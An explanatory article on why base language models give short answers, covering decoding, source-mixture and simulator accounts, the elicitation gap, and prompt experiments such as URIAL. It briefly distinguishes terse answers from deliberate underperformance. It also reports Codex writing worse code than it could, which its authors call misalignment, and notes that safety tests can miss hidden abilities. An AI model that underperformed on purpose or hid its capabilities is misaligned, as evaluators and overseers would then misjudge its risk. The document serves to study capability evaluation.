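# Short answers from base language models and what they show about the models' abilities

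## What a base model is and why its short answers matter

A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. It only continues whatever text a user gives it. Developers turn base models into assistants such as ChatGPT through post-training, which uses example replies, reinforcement learning or both to teach the model to answer questions and follow instructions.

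When the text is a question, a base model often continues it with an answer, but usually a short one, such as a few words, a bare list, or the kind of remark people leave on a forum. This may mean that the model can't do much better. Since 2020, researchers have also proposed, in various forms, that the model is imitating the kind of text in which such a question usually appears, and that a different prompt would produce a much fuller answer.

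A developer who compares base models before paying for post-training may reject a good one because it tends to give short answers. A safety test that records a hidden ability as a missing one will underrate the risk. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with little data and computing power may be able to bring out an ability that a model already has, whereas teaching it a new one takes more of both.

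### How a base model produces text

At each step the network takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. A small program around the network picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes the same loop. In an illustration from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for". The most likely next word is "all", with a probability of 0.44, and "the" has a probability of 0.33. Once "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77.

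The starting text is called the prompt, and changing it does not alter the network. Jurafsky and Martin turn prediction into question answering with a prompt that consists of "Q:", a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and "A:". "Charles" is then a likely next token, and "Darwin" is likely to follow it. The two letters mark the text as one in which an answer follows. Words around a question that indicate what kind of document the model is continuing are the question's framing. A user can also put worked questions and answers (demonstrations) before the real question, or supply the first word or two of the answer (a cue) and let the model continue.

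How the program picks a token is a separate choice, the decoding method. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest one:

x_n = argmax p(x | x_1, …, x_{n−1})

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same text each time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "the" would follow "thanks for" about one time in three. The temperature setting controls how far the draw favours the most likely tokens, and at zero sampling amounts to greedy decoding. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) explains that in practice every token in the vocabulary has a probability above zero. Any text can therefore come out of a sampled model, given enough draws, which makes it hard to define what a model "can" produce.

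The loop also needs a stopping rule. Developers usually mark the end of each training document with a special token. The network learns to predict this token like any other, and the program stops when it comes up. Users can also cap the number of tokens, or cut the output at a chosen string such as a line break or the next "Q:". If a user stops the output at the first line break, a model that was about to begin a list on the next line will appear to have given no list. Without such a limit, a base model may answer in one sentence and then continue for pages, because many web pages follow one question with another. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared two base models with three post-trained versions of them, token by token. In all three pairs, the end-of-text token was among those that post-training often moved up from a low rank, so post-training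 apparently teaches a model when to stop.

### A terse answer beside a full one

Lin and colleagues also give two answers to the question "Can you tell me some common types of renewable energy sources?" The terse answer names five sources in nine words. The full answer explains each source and runs to about 250 words.

| The terse answer | What the full answer adds |
|---|---|
| Solar energy | Panels turn sunlight into electricity with no moving parts |
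| Wind energy | Turbines turn moving air into mechanical power, to pump water or generate electricity |
| Hydropower | Generators capture energy from falling or fast water, at dams, in the sea or in small streams |
| Geothermal energy | Heat from deep underground warms buildings or generates electricity |
| Biomass energy | Plant and animal matter stores energy from the sun; people burn it or make biofuel from it |

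People prepared both answers as demonstrations for use in prompts. Neither is a recorded reply from a base model, so the pair illustrates the difference but isn't evidence that any model's answers differ in this way. A terse answer here means one that addresses the question but gives much less than a full answer would. Nothing in the terse answer is wrong. The full answer contains less information than its length suggests, because about a fifth of it is a greeting and a closing paragraph. It also wrongly claims that solar panels do no damage to the environment.

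Word count is an unreliable way to tell such answers apart, especially with base models. Lin and colleagues report that base models typically repeat the question, make up further questions, add surrounding context, or answer in a way that people find unhelpful. In one of their comparisons, a Llama 2 model's outputs averaged 162 words under a bare template and 87 after a few plain demonstrations, but the shorter outputs scored slightly higher for helpfulness.

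GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave a well-known example of running on. *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022) reports that a user who asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get back a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, then another about the big bang. Such output could be any length and contain no answer, so only the part that addresses the question should count towards the answer's length.

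### The claim, and what it does not say

The claim about terse answers has three parts:

1. Short replies follow the kind of text that the prompt resembles.
2. The content of a fuller reply is already in the model.
3. Default answers therefore understate what the model can do.

These three claims need separate tests, because each can fail while another holds. A model might closely match the register of its prompt and still have no more information about geothermal energy than its short answer contains. A textbook-style prompt would then produce five confident paragraphs of made-up content. Or the model might be able to give a fuller answer, but its default score could still be fair because the test requires only a letter from A to D, and a longer reply would not raise the score. We can conclude that the score understates the model's ability only if both of the other claims hold and the task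 rewards fuller content.

Even before any experiment, the training data gives good reason to take the imitation part seriously. According to Serrano and colleagues, that data usually includes news, books, Wikipedia and other edited web text, and for some models it also includes casual writing from social media and forums. People who answer questions on forums are often in a hurry. A model that predicts their text well must give hurried answers substantial probability, even if it has also learned a lot from encyclopedias.

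This differs from deliberate underperformance, in which a model gives a worse answer than it could to serve some end. A base model that follows a casual question with a casual answer is doing well at the only task it was trained on. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described GPT-3's trouble with the moon landing as "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". "Trying" is figurative here. The explanation doesn't require the model to recognise a test or withhold a better answer. Changing the prompt should therefore be enough to change the answer.

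### Where the idea comes from

The early discussion was about GPT-3, and much of it was anecdotal. In July 2020 the essayist Gwern (2020) wrote that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." The evidence was Gwern's own experience that some other prompt and settings eventually worked in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had failed. Gwern was right that a failure doesn't prove the absence of knowledge, since one bad answer shows only what happened with one prompt and one draw. But one good answer may prove less than Gwern claimed, depending on how the user found it.

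A year later, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment on Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code. An appendix to their paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, covers cases in which Codex wrote worse code than it could. They expected such cases because Codex, they argued, is better described as continuing the prompt in line with its training data than as helping the user. It should therefore complete confused code with more confused code, even if it can write good code.

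To check, the researchers took 158 programming problems with automatic tests and wrote subtly buggy solutions for 30 of them, with mistakes such as an off-by-one error or a single wrong character. Some prompts placed three of these buggy solutions before the problem Codex had to solve. Others had three correct solutions or no examples. The problem to be solved never appeared among the examples, and the temperature was low, at 0.2. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the difference grew with the size of the model. An instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. With no examples, Codex still performed clearly below its best.

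Chen and colleagues called this misalignment and defined the term operationally. A model is misaligned with a user's intent if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. It counts as capable of a task if people can get it to do the task by prompting, fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, changing the network directly, or using another technique that draws on what is already there "rather than adding new capabilities". It also counts as capable if it can do another task that requires the first.

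The experiment supports the ability half of this better than the telling-apart half. Codex did write better code when given correct examples. But the researchers only assumed that light fine-tuning would teach it to detect the instruction to write correct code; they did not run the fine-tuning. They also considered a more mundane explanation, that strange input had confused the model. They replied that GitHub, the source of the training code, is full of poor code, and that they had designed the bugs to be common ones. This argument is reasonable, and it fits the finding that the gap grew with model size, since one might expect a larger model to be harder to confuse. But it does not rule out confusion the way a control would.

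Around the same time, discussions of alignment considered a more everyday case, health advice. GPT-3's training text included a vast amount about symptoms and remedies, arguably enough for better advice than a stranger on the internet would give, but when asked about an illness, it tended to write like that stranger. Optimists thought that the model had sound medical knowledge and that the task was to get at it. The objection was that the model might hold many true and false statements about illness with no way to tell them apart. Someone would then have to filter its answers, and the good advice would owe as much to the filter as to the model. The Codex experiment avoids this difficulty because running the tests settles which code is good, but there is no such test for advice about a persistent cough.

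OpenAI next retrained GPT-3 on human feedback and named the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, explained that predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), said the process could be thought of as "unlocking" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining and so could teach only a limited amount. The figure makes this plausible, but 2% of pretraining is still a lot of training, so the process could also have taught the model new abilities.

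### Latent capability and the elicitation gap

Chen and colleagues' definition is circular. It counts a technique as evidence of ability when the technique draws on latent abilities and adds none, but that is what anyone applying the definition wants to find out. The bound "far less data than pretraining" is also loose. A billion words would be a small fraction of a modern training set but could still teach a model a good deal.

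More strictly, a model has a latent capability for a task if some prompt, decoding method and stopping rule, or a small amount of further training, gets it to perform the task at a stated level on new questions. The prompt, settings or training must not supply the content on which the score depends, and the model need not already perform the task by default. The definition includes a stated level because a model that gives every token some probability will produce a perfect answer by luck if sampled enough times. If one perfect answer were enough, every model would count as having every ability. The questions must be new so that answers the model has just read don't count.

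The elicitation gap puts a number on the difference. Let s stand for a set-up (prompt, decoding method, stopping rule and any light training), A(s) for the model's score under it, s₀ for the default set-up, and S for all the set-ups that somebody has tried, including the default. Then

gap = max over s in S of A(s) − A(s₀)

The best set-up tried is rarely the best possible one, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one. It may also be smaller if the tester chose the set-up using the same questions that produced the score, because some of that set-up's lead over the others will then be luck. Testers can avoid this second problem by choosing the set-up on one batch of questions and scoring it on another.

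Results with GPT-3 show how much depends on S. Ouyang and colleagues had people compare outputs from GPT-3 and InstructGPT, both with 175 billion parameters. The raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few demonstrations. Prompting closed part of the gap, and an evaluator who had tried only prompting would have mistaken that partial improvement for all that was possible. These figures measure which answers people preferred, which may depend as much on style as on content.

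Donoway and colleagues offer a way out of the circle for the case where the help consists of training. They start from the observation that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical in a model's default behaviour, and they propose to measure how much information training has to put in. Take n training examples, each an input x_i with a correct label y_i. Before the model trains on an example, record its loss ℓ on the label, which is the number of bits needed to encode the label using the model's own predictions. (If the model gives the right label a probability of one in eight, the cost is three bits.) After training, measure the average loss L_test of the finished model θ* on new examples. The excess description length is

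EDL = Σ [ ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) − L_test(θ*) ], summed over i = 1, …, n

where θ_{i−1} is the model just before example i. The sum adds up how much worse the model did along the way than it does at the end. Suppose, with invented figures, that the loss stays at 2 bits for ten examples and then drops to 0.1 for good. The total is 19 bits, however long training continues. If the same drop takes ten thousand examples, the total is 19,000 bits, and it is hard to maintain that the ability was there all along.

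Two of their toy models are directly relevant to short answers. In one, a model picks up the format of the answers from the first few examples, so its performance improves quickly at first without it learning the task. A model that only needs to see that answers should come with explanations might improve in the same way. In the other, a single example removes many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind the data, so even a few examples can carry a lot of information.

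### How much help may a prompt give?

Donoway and colleagues' measure applies to training. Prompts raise the same difficulty more sharply, because a prompt can contain some or all of the answer. Suppose a base model answers the question about renewable energy with just the five names, and a tester wants to know whether it could have explained them. Presenting the text as a page from a school encyclopedia tells the model nothing about energy. A cue such as "There are five main types" tells it the number. A prompt that lists the five names and asks for a sentence on each supplies the whole terse answer but none of the explanations. If the tester puts Lin and colleagues' long answer in the prompt as a demonstration and then asks about renewable energy again, the model can score full marks by copying.

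Whether a prompt is fair therefore depends on whether it contains the content that earns marks. The same long demonstration is good help for a question about common types of cloud, because it shows the shape of an answer and contains none of the facts. A prompt that names geothermal energy is acceptable if the marks are for explaining how geothermal energy works, but not if they are for listing energy sources.

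When the comparison is hard to make by eye, a tester can put wrong answers in the demonstrations and check whether the model does worse. Jurafsky and Martin report that demonstrations seem to work mainly by showing the task and the output format, and that even demonstrations with wrong answers can improve results. If a model does as well with wrong demonstrations as with correct ones, the demonstrations were not the source of its facts. A drop in performance is harder to interpret, because a model may follow bad examples with bad work, as Codex did.

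A tester can also help the model through choices that don't appear in any prompt. Suppose a tester tries eight prompts on a multiple-choice question with four options and keeps whichever prompt gives the right letter. A choice among eight can carry three bits of information, and the answer contains only two, so the tester may have supplied all of it. Gwern's experience of eventually finding a prompt that worked has this weakness, because somebody had to recognise that it had worked. Fixing the prompt in advance addresses the problem. If the tester picks one of eight prompts and keeps it for a thousand such questions, that choice supplies at most three bits, while the answers contain two thousand. The filter in the health-advice debate is the same problem on a larger scale, since a doctor who picks the one sound reply out of fifty has contributed a good part of the advice.

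## What next-token prediction implies about answer length

A model's pretraining loss is the average number of bits needed to encode each next token, and it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If one in seven written answers to a certain kind of question is longer than 100 words, the best possible predictor gives long answers a total probability of one in seven. A higher probability would raise the loss, no matter how useful long answers might be to a reader.

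*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) states this formally. Minimising the loss is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the distribution of the training text and the model's distribution. If the data were representative and training fully converged, a model's replies would be distributed like people's. No real model meets these conditions exactly, so the match is approximate.

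### Answers as a mixture of sources

What follows a question depends on where the question appears. The same question about renewable energy might come from a forum thread, a quiz or a reference article. Let x be the question, y the answer and s the kind of source. Then

p(y | x) = Σ p(s | x) p(y | x, s), summed over all kinds of source s

The factor p(s | x) is the weight of a source, the probability that a text containing this question is of that kind. The factor p(y | x, s) is the probability of the answer within that kind of text. The equation is the law of total probability, which holds for any way of sorting documents into kinds, so it is not a claim about neural networks. Two further claims could be false: that a trained model approximates this sum, and that sources with short answers have most of the weight for everyday questions.

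The numbers in this example are invented.

| Kind of source | Weight by default | Chance of more than 100 words | Weight after an encyclopedia-style heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum comment | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Quiz list | 0.25 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Reference article | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

By default, the chance of a long answer is

0.60 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.15

Now put a heading f above the question, and suppose that such a heading is 20 times likelier before a reference article than before either of the other two. Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

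p(s | x, f) ∝ p(f | x, s) p(s | x)

The article's weight goes from 0.15 to 3.00, and dividing all three weights by their new total of 3.85 makes them sum to one again. The chance of a long answer is now (0.03 + 0 + 2.40) / 3.85, or about 0.63. Only these three weights have changed, while the network and the chance that an article runs past 100 words are the same as before.

A weaker heading, only twice as likely before an article as before a forum comment, would raise the chance of a long answer to 0.23. No heading that works only by shifting the weights between articles and forum comments could raise it above 0.80. The example also shows that length is a poor sign of an article-like answer, since by default one long answer in five is a forum comment.

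The weights on possible sources keep changing as the model produces its answer, because each new token is evidence about the source, just as the heading is. If the first few words are 20 times more likely in an article, the chance of a long answer again rises to 0.63. A user can cause this by supplying those words as a cue. A jokey first word drawn by chance can have the opposite effect by making the rest of a forum comment more likely.

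The decoding method also affects how often long answers appear. Sampling from the default mixture gives a long answer 15% of the time, so ten samples have about an 80% chance of including at least one. Greedy decoding may never give one. If the most likely first word is typical of a forum comment, every greedy answer starts with it, and each further word in that style increases the weight on forum comments. With the heading in place, the most likely first word probably comes from an article, and every greedy answer may be long. A moderate shift in the weights can therefore change greedy answers from all short to all long. Other decoding methods may produce answers, including worked reasoning, that greedy decoding misses.

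### Models as simulators of authors

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, warned against imagining a single person continuing the prompt. They argued that GPT-3's output covers every way that any person might continue it, as if from "a superposition of authors". A good prompt should therefore fit the wanted continuation but not the unwanted ones. When they asked GPT-3 for a translation, it sometimes carried on in French, or printed blanks and underscores as if for a student to fill in. The model had not attempted the translation in these cases, so they are weak evidence about its French. Reynolds and McDonell recommended reporting benchmark scores both with and without such cases.

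In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) describes a small experiment with an imagined encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. One type believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network on them without author labels. Of the articles the network produced, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author and 36% fitted only the third type. A simple linear classifier identified the type of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A articles, the network produced A statements 89% of the time.

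Unlike the equation, this experiment shows that a network trained only on prediction can develop an internal counterpart to the source weights, which a researcher can read and set. But the toy authors differed only in their beliefs, not in how much they wrote, and real authors do not fall into three clean types. For larger models, Andreas relied on published results, including those on TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite popular false answers. Introducing the answers as the work of a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful ones from about 38% to 58%, although the introduction contained nothing about the questions. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered the share to less than 20%.

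*Simulators* (janus, 2022) distinguished the model (the simulator) from the characters and processes that appear in its text (the simulacra). On this view, a better predictor can also predict careless writers more accurately, so default answers need not become fuller as models improve. janus concluded that no benchmark of default behaviour is guaranteed to measure the upper limit of a model's abilities.

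Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) preferred to speak of role play, but they noted in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that the metaphor wrongly suggests an actor who has studied one part in advance, whereas a language model never settles on a single character. In their example, a user playing twenty questions asks the model to reveal the object it was "thinking of" and then regenerates the reply. The model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. Similarly, a model that answers tersely, like a hurried forum user, has not settled on that character, and another sample from the same prompt may read like a textbook. Shanahan and colleagues add that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM". If so, there is no special reason to treat the default answer as representative of the model's knowledge.

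In *Simulators*, janus objected to describing language models as role-playing because this can imply a player behind the roles with wishes of its own, and janus saw no evidence of one. Pretraining never samples the model's output or scores its consequences, so it would not teach a model to steer the text towards a goal.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the same idea to assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from Anthropic. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They explain weak code from base models much as Chen and colleagues explained Codex's, by noting that good code is not always the most probable continuation. In the strictest version of their view, fine-tuning works like the heading in the invented example, because each training example counts as evidence about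 who is writing and shifts the weights accordingly.

Even after post-training, a model's output can depend heavily on the surrounding text. In one demonstration, Claude Opus 4.6 received the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue formatting. It continued with the closing brackets and metadata of a programming notebook instead of writing a poem, as if the request were text stored in the file.

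Kang and colleagues compared models' replies with people's on Reddit and in two collections of messages to chatbots. They scored the similarity from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two sets of text are indistinguishable. Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97, substantially higher than the instruction-tuned versions.

In another of their tests, models played a traveller with a list of private wishes, such as outdoor seating. When greeted with "Hi, how are you doing today?", the human traveller and the base model each replied with a few words of thanks, while the tuned model went straight to its restaurant requirements. Across the test, tuned models expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 wishes per message, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people. Kang and colleagues caution that the counts for tuned models are inflated, because those models repeated the wishes word for word, which made them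 easier to spot. The result is still good evidence for the imitation part of the claim about terse answers, because the base models had more to mention but mentioned about as much as a person would. It is weaker evidence about factual questions, where the model isn't given the content of its answer.

### Objections to the simulator accounts

A mixture with enough sources can explain any output. If a model answers in three words, one can always suppose that sources with three-word answers had the most weight. This explanation becomes testable only when someone independently measures the sources in the training data, or predicts which framing will lengthen the answer and by roughly how much.

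Some behaviour may not come from the data. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) distinguishes behaviour found in both the training data and the output from behaviour found in only one of them. One example found only in the output is the empty translation, where a translation model's preferred output has no words. Long-range consistency in stories is given as an example found only in the data, because models had yet to match people at it in very long documents. If a model has learned the opening of a reference article well and the rest badly, giving articles more weight will produce longer answers that get worse after the opening.

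Models also imitate people unevenly. Kang and colleagues found it hard to make models "unknow" things to imitate less educated people. Base models reproduced typical human errors, but usually less often than people do. A model that writes like a hurried forum user may therefore know more than a real one. That fits the idea that models keep their knowledge when they write casually, but it departs from pure imitation.

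There is also evidence against the idea that fine-tuning only shifts weights, and Marks and colleagues present some of it themselves. They cite a chess experiment by Donoway and colleagues in which small models appeared to learn to solve hard puzzles from scratch. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss decided between a harmless probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water. It produced the harmless outcome 88% of the time and the poisoning outcome 1% of the time, while its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds in such tests. This shows that post-training had changed predictions outside the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

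### Missing knowledge

The simplest alternative explanation for a short answer is that the model couldn't have given a fuller one. An analogy from Marks and colleagues applies here. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have written the mistake on purpose or may not know the right figure, and the line reads the same either way. Similarly, a short answer alone doesn't show whether the model could have given a fuller one.

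Missing knowledge explains wrong answers better than it explains short ones, since a model can match the form of an article without having the facts. A model may also imitate people who know little and write little, but even then the answer is short because of imitation. Imitation and missing knowledge may both explain the wrong answers on TruthfulQA. The Professor Smith prompt turned many false answers into truthful ones, so the default score had understated the model's ability. Another 42% of answers remained wrong, which Andreas attributes partly to gaps in factual knowledge. A better prompt might have corrected some of them, but we can't tell how many from this experiment.

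### Decoding that favours short output

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each is below one, so every extra token lowers the total. Suppose each token has a probability of 0.5 in a five-token answer and 0.9 in a fifty-token answer. The long answer has a total probability of about 0.005, compared with 0.031 for the short one, even though each of its tokens is more probable. A decoding method that searches for the most probable complete answer will choose the short one.

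Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a search procedure that is guaranteed to find a translation model's most probable output. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German, and for 51.8% of them, the most probable translation was empty. For sentences above 40 tokens, it was almost always empty.

Greedy decoding on the same model gave no empty translations, and its output was about as long as the human reference translations. Beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step, did equally well when it kept ten. Greedy decoding picks the most likely next token without comparing short answers with long ones, so it stops only when the end token is the most likely. The bias towards short output therefore comes from searching hard for the most probable whole answer. It does not explain well why a base model gives short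 replies under greedy decoding or sampling, which are the usual methods.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, found the same pattern in a general base model. LLaMA-7B's most probable output was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned on full responses, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. When LLaMA's most probable output was not empty, the request was usually for a fact with a single answer.

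They also showed that a perfectly trained model could behave this way. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a small share of the training examples are instead one of ten bad outputs, a good translation remains the most probable output as long as that share is below one third. But if a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, each one is so improbable that a bad output becomes the most probable even if only one training example in a trillion is bad. Someone sampling from the model would see that bad output about once in a trillion draws. A trace of blank text in the training data could therefore be enough to make an empty translation the most probable output, so Holtzman and colleagues may be wrong to treat empty translations as unconnected with that data.

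### Dull replies in earlier dialogue models

Dialogue models of the mid-2010s, which learned from pairs of messages and replies, had a related problem. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) reported that these models tended to give safe replies like "I don't know" whatever the message was.

The training data is partly responsible for dull replies. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) points out that people often say "I don't know", and that dull replies resemble one another while interesting replies are all different. If, to use invented numbers, 10% of replies are "I don't know" and the other 90% are spread evenly over 10,000 different sentences, "I don't know" is about 1,100 times as likely as any other reply. A search for the most probable reply will always find it, whereas sampling will produce it about one time in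 ten. The same reasoning applies to Yoshida and colleagues' paper abstracts.

Li and colleagues proposed choosing the reply T to a message S by how closely the two belong together. One version of their rule is

T* = argmax [ log p(T | S) − λ log p(T) ]

The second term penalises replies that are common after any message, and λ sets the size of the penalty. For example, "I don't know" might have a probability of 0.02 both after this message and in general, while a specific reply might have a probability of 0.001 after this message and 0.000001 in general. With λ set to 1, the specific reply scores much higher, because the message makes it a thousand times more likely but doesn't change the probability of "I don't know".

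According to *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), Li and colleagues applied the rule only when producing replies, because training with it was difficult. The better replies must therefore have had some probability in the ordinary model. Li and colleagues reported gains in human ratings and automatic scores on two sets of conversations. However, *Learning from Perturbations* (2021) reports that such methods often fail to make replies more informative. A rule that penalises common replies will favour unusual ones, which can still be uninformative.

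### Stopping rules

With a cap of 50 tokens, no answer can exceed 100 words, whatever weight the model gives each kind of source. Stopping at the first line break can reverse the apparent effect of a good framing. A reference article may open with a title on its own line, so a prompt that makes an article more likely could shorten the recorded answer from a sentence to a title. An output limit is the easiest explanation to check, because a tester can remove the limit and read what comes next.

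### What each explanation predicts

Several of these explanations can apply to the same answer, so a single comparison rarely shows which ones do. A longer answer under a new framing is consistent with imitation, but if the added detail is false, it is also consistent with missing knowledge, so someone has to check the facts. The effect of question difficulty is even harder to interpret, because people often discuss hard questions in more specialised places than easy ones, and a model that imitates those discussions might give its fullest answers to the questions it understands least.

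| Explanation | If the framing changes | If the decoding changes | If the training data changes | If the questions get harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of sources | Length and detail follow the kind of document, and the added detail is often correct | Sampling gives some full answers; greedy decoding mostly gives the commonest kind | More full-length answers lengthen the default, even without new facts | Length follows how people usually answer such questions |
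| Missing knowledge | Answers may get longer, but the added detail is wrong or empty | No method gives reliably correct detail | Only text that contains the missing facts helps | Accuracy falls, most of all on obscure topics |
| Search for the most probable answer | Helps only if it makes empty and stock replies much rarer | The problem mostly disappears under greedy decoding or sampling | Removing blank and stock replies helps | Open-ended questions suffer most, whether or not they are hard |
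| Stopping rule | Matters only if the layout changes, such as the place of the first line break | Little change until the tester lifts the limit | Little change unless the usual layout changes | Little change, except that longer answers lose more |

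## Prompt experiments: the same model under different framings

A researcher can test whether short answers come from imitation or missing knowledge by asking the same model the same questions under several prompts, without training the model further. The main check is whether the detail added by a new framing is correct.

### How much of a tuned answer the base model predicts

Lin and colleagues started from the other end, with full answers that a post-trained model had already written. They wanted to know how much of each answer the base model would also have predicted. One of their pairs was Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta, and Llama-2-7B-chat, the assistant that Meta made from it. For each of 1,000 instructions, the comparison had four steps:

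1. The tuned model answers the instruction by greedy decoding.
2. At each position in the answer, the base model receives the instruction and everything the tuned model has written up to that point.
3. The base model's probabilities give a ranking of all possible next tokens.
4. The researchers look up the rank of the token that the tuned model actually chose.

The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining 7.8% are the "shifted" positions. Two other tuned models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, differed less from their base models, with 4.8% and 5.2% of positions shifted.

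Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or part of refusals, such as "cannot". Words that stated facts were mostly unshifted. Asked for the smallest dog breed, the tuned model named the Chihuahua and gave its weight and length, and the base model already ranked most of those tokens first. The differences between the two models were largest near the start of an answer and shrank as it went on.

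These percentages don't measure how well the base model would answer by itself, because at every position it continues text that the tuned model wrote. If disagreements were evenly spread, a base model decoding greedily would depart from the tuned model's answer at around the fourth or fifth token. Because they cluster near the start, it would usually depart sooner, and the rest of its answer might then be a forum comment. The mixture account predicts the close agreement later on, since few kinds of document begin with thirty words of polite, organised explanation and then turn into something else.

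Some of the agreement is also trivial. Grammar determines many tokens, and almost any language model will complete "Chihuahua" once it has the first half. Agreement also doesn't show that a statement is true, because the tuned model may have inherited an error from the base model. The comparison does make it unlikely that post-training supplied most of the facts in these answers, but it doesn't show whether a prompt could get the base model to produce them on its own.

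### The URIAL prompt

To find out, Lin and colleagues wrote URIAL, a 1,011-token prompt that stays the same for every question. It opens with a system prompt, a paragraph of general instructions to give helpful, honest, well-structured and detailed answers. Three demonstrations follow. In the first, the assistant declines to explain how to torture a friend who stole money. In the second, it tells a detective how to question a suspect lawfully. The third is the long answer about renewable energy. All three answers start with a greeting, and the last two give their main points in a numbered list.

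The test set contained 1,000 instructions from nine existing collections. GPT-4 served as the judge model for the 800 ordinary instructions and scored each answer from 1 to 5 on factuality, depth and three other qualities. ChatGPT scored the safety of the answers to the other 200. Llama-2-7B produced these results:

| Prompt | Average words | Factuality | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare template with headings for the question and answer | 162 | 3.14 | 2.69 |
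| Three plain demonstrations | 87 | 3.56 | 2.67 |
| Three demonstrations chosen for similarity to each question | 157 | 4.00 | 3.62 |
| URIAL: three restyled demonstrations and a system prompt | 200 | 4.16 | 3.88 |
| No demonstrations, but the tuned model (Llama-2-7B-chat) | 247 | 4.26 | 3.91 |

The plain demonstrations had short answers, such as the nine-word list of energy sources, and they led the model to write shorter outputs with almost no loss of depth. URIAL more than doubled the output length, and factuality also rose. If the model had been filling the longer format with invented content, factuality should have fallen. The new facts can't have come from the prompt, because its three fixed examples don't contain the answers to 800 assorted questions.

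This is good evidence that the fuller content was already in the model, but the comparison has two weaknesses. URIAL both changed the style of the demonstrations and added a system prompt, so the table doesn't show which change helped. The scores also come from a judge model, and such models tend to give longer answers higher scores. GPT-4's factuality score rates an answer as a whole, which is less reliable than counting checked facts.

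Human annotators also compared 100 pairs of answers, each with one from Mistral-7B under URIAL and one from its tuned version. They called 71% of the pairs ties and preferred URIAL in 20% and the tuned model in 9%. This supports the claim that URIAL can match post-training on these questions. The result is weaker evidence about terse answers, because nobody compared URIAL's answers with those from the plain demonstrations.

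The particular examples seem to matter little. Mistral-7B scored 4.64 overall with a different set of three, against 4.63 with the original set. With the larger Llama-2-70B, the renewable-energy example and the system prompt were enough to raise factuality from 3.78 under the bare template to 4.54. The answers became slightly shorter, from 167 words to 155, so in this case length alone can't explain the higher score.

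### Marking where an answer begins and ends

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, took URIAL apart. They added and removed its headings, system prompt and demonstrations separately, using three sizes of Llama 2 and 200 of the same instructions, half ordinary and half about safety. GPT-4o was the judge. The results for the 70-billion-parameter model show how differently the parts work:

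| Text around the question | Average words | Factuality | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 2.46 | 1.57 |
| Headings | 94 | 4.03 | 2.09 |
| Headings and system prompt | 94 | 4.15 | 2.66 |
| Headings and demonstrations | 172 | 4.73 | 4.30 |
| All three | 175 | 4.79 | 4.33 |

The headings contain no information about any topic, yet they raised factuality by more than a point and a half. The low score for the question alone must therefore mainly reflect a failure to answer. Han (2023) suggests in *In-Context Alignment* that this happens because a web page may list a question among related ones and answer none of them. A heading such as "Answer:" makes such a continuation much less likely. However, depth rose by only half a point, and the answers became shorter.

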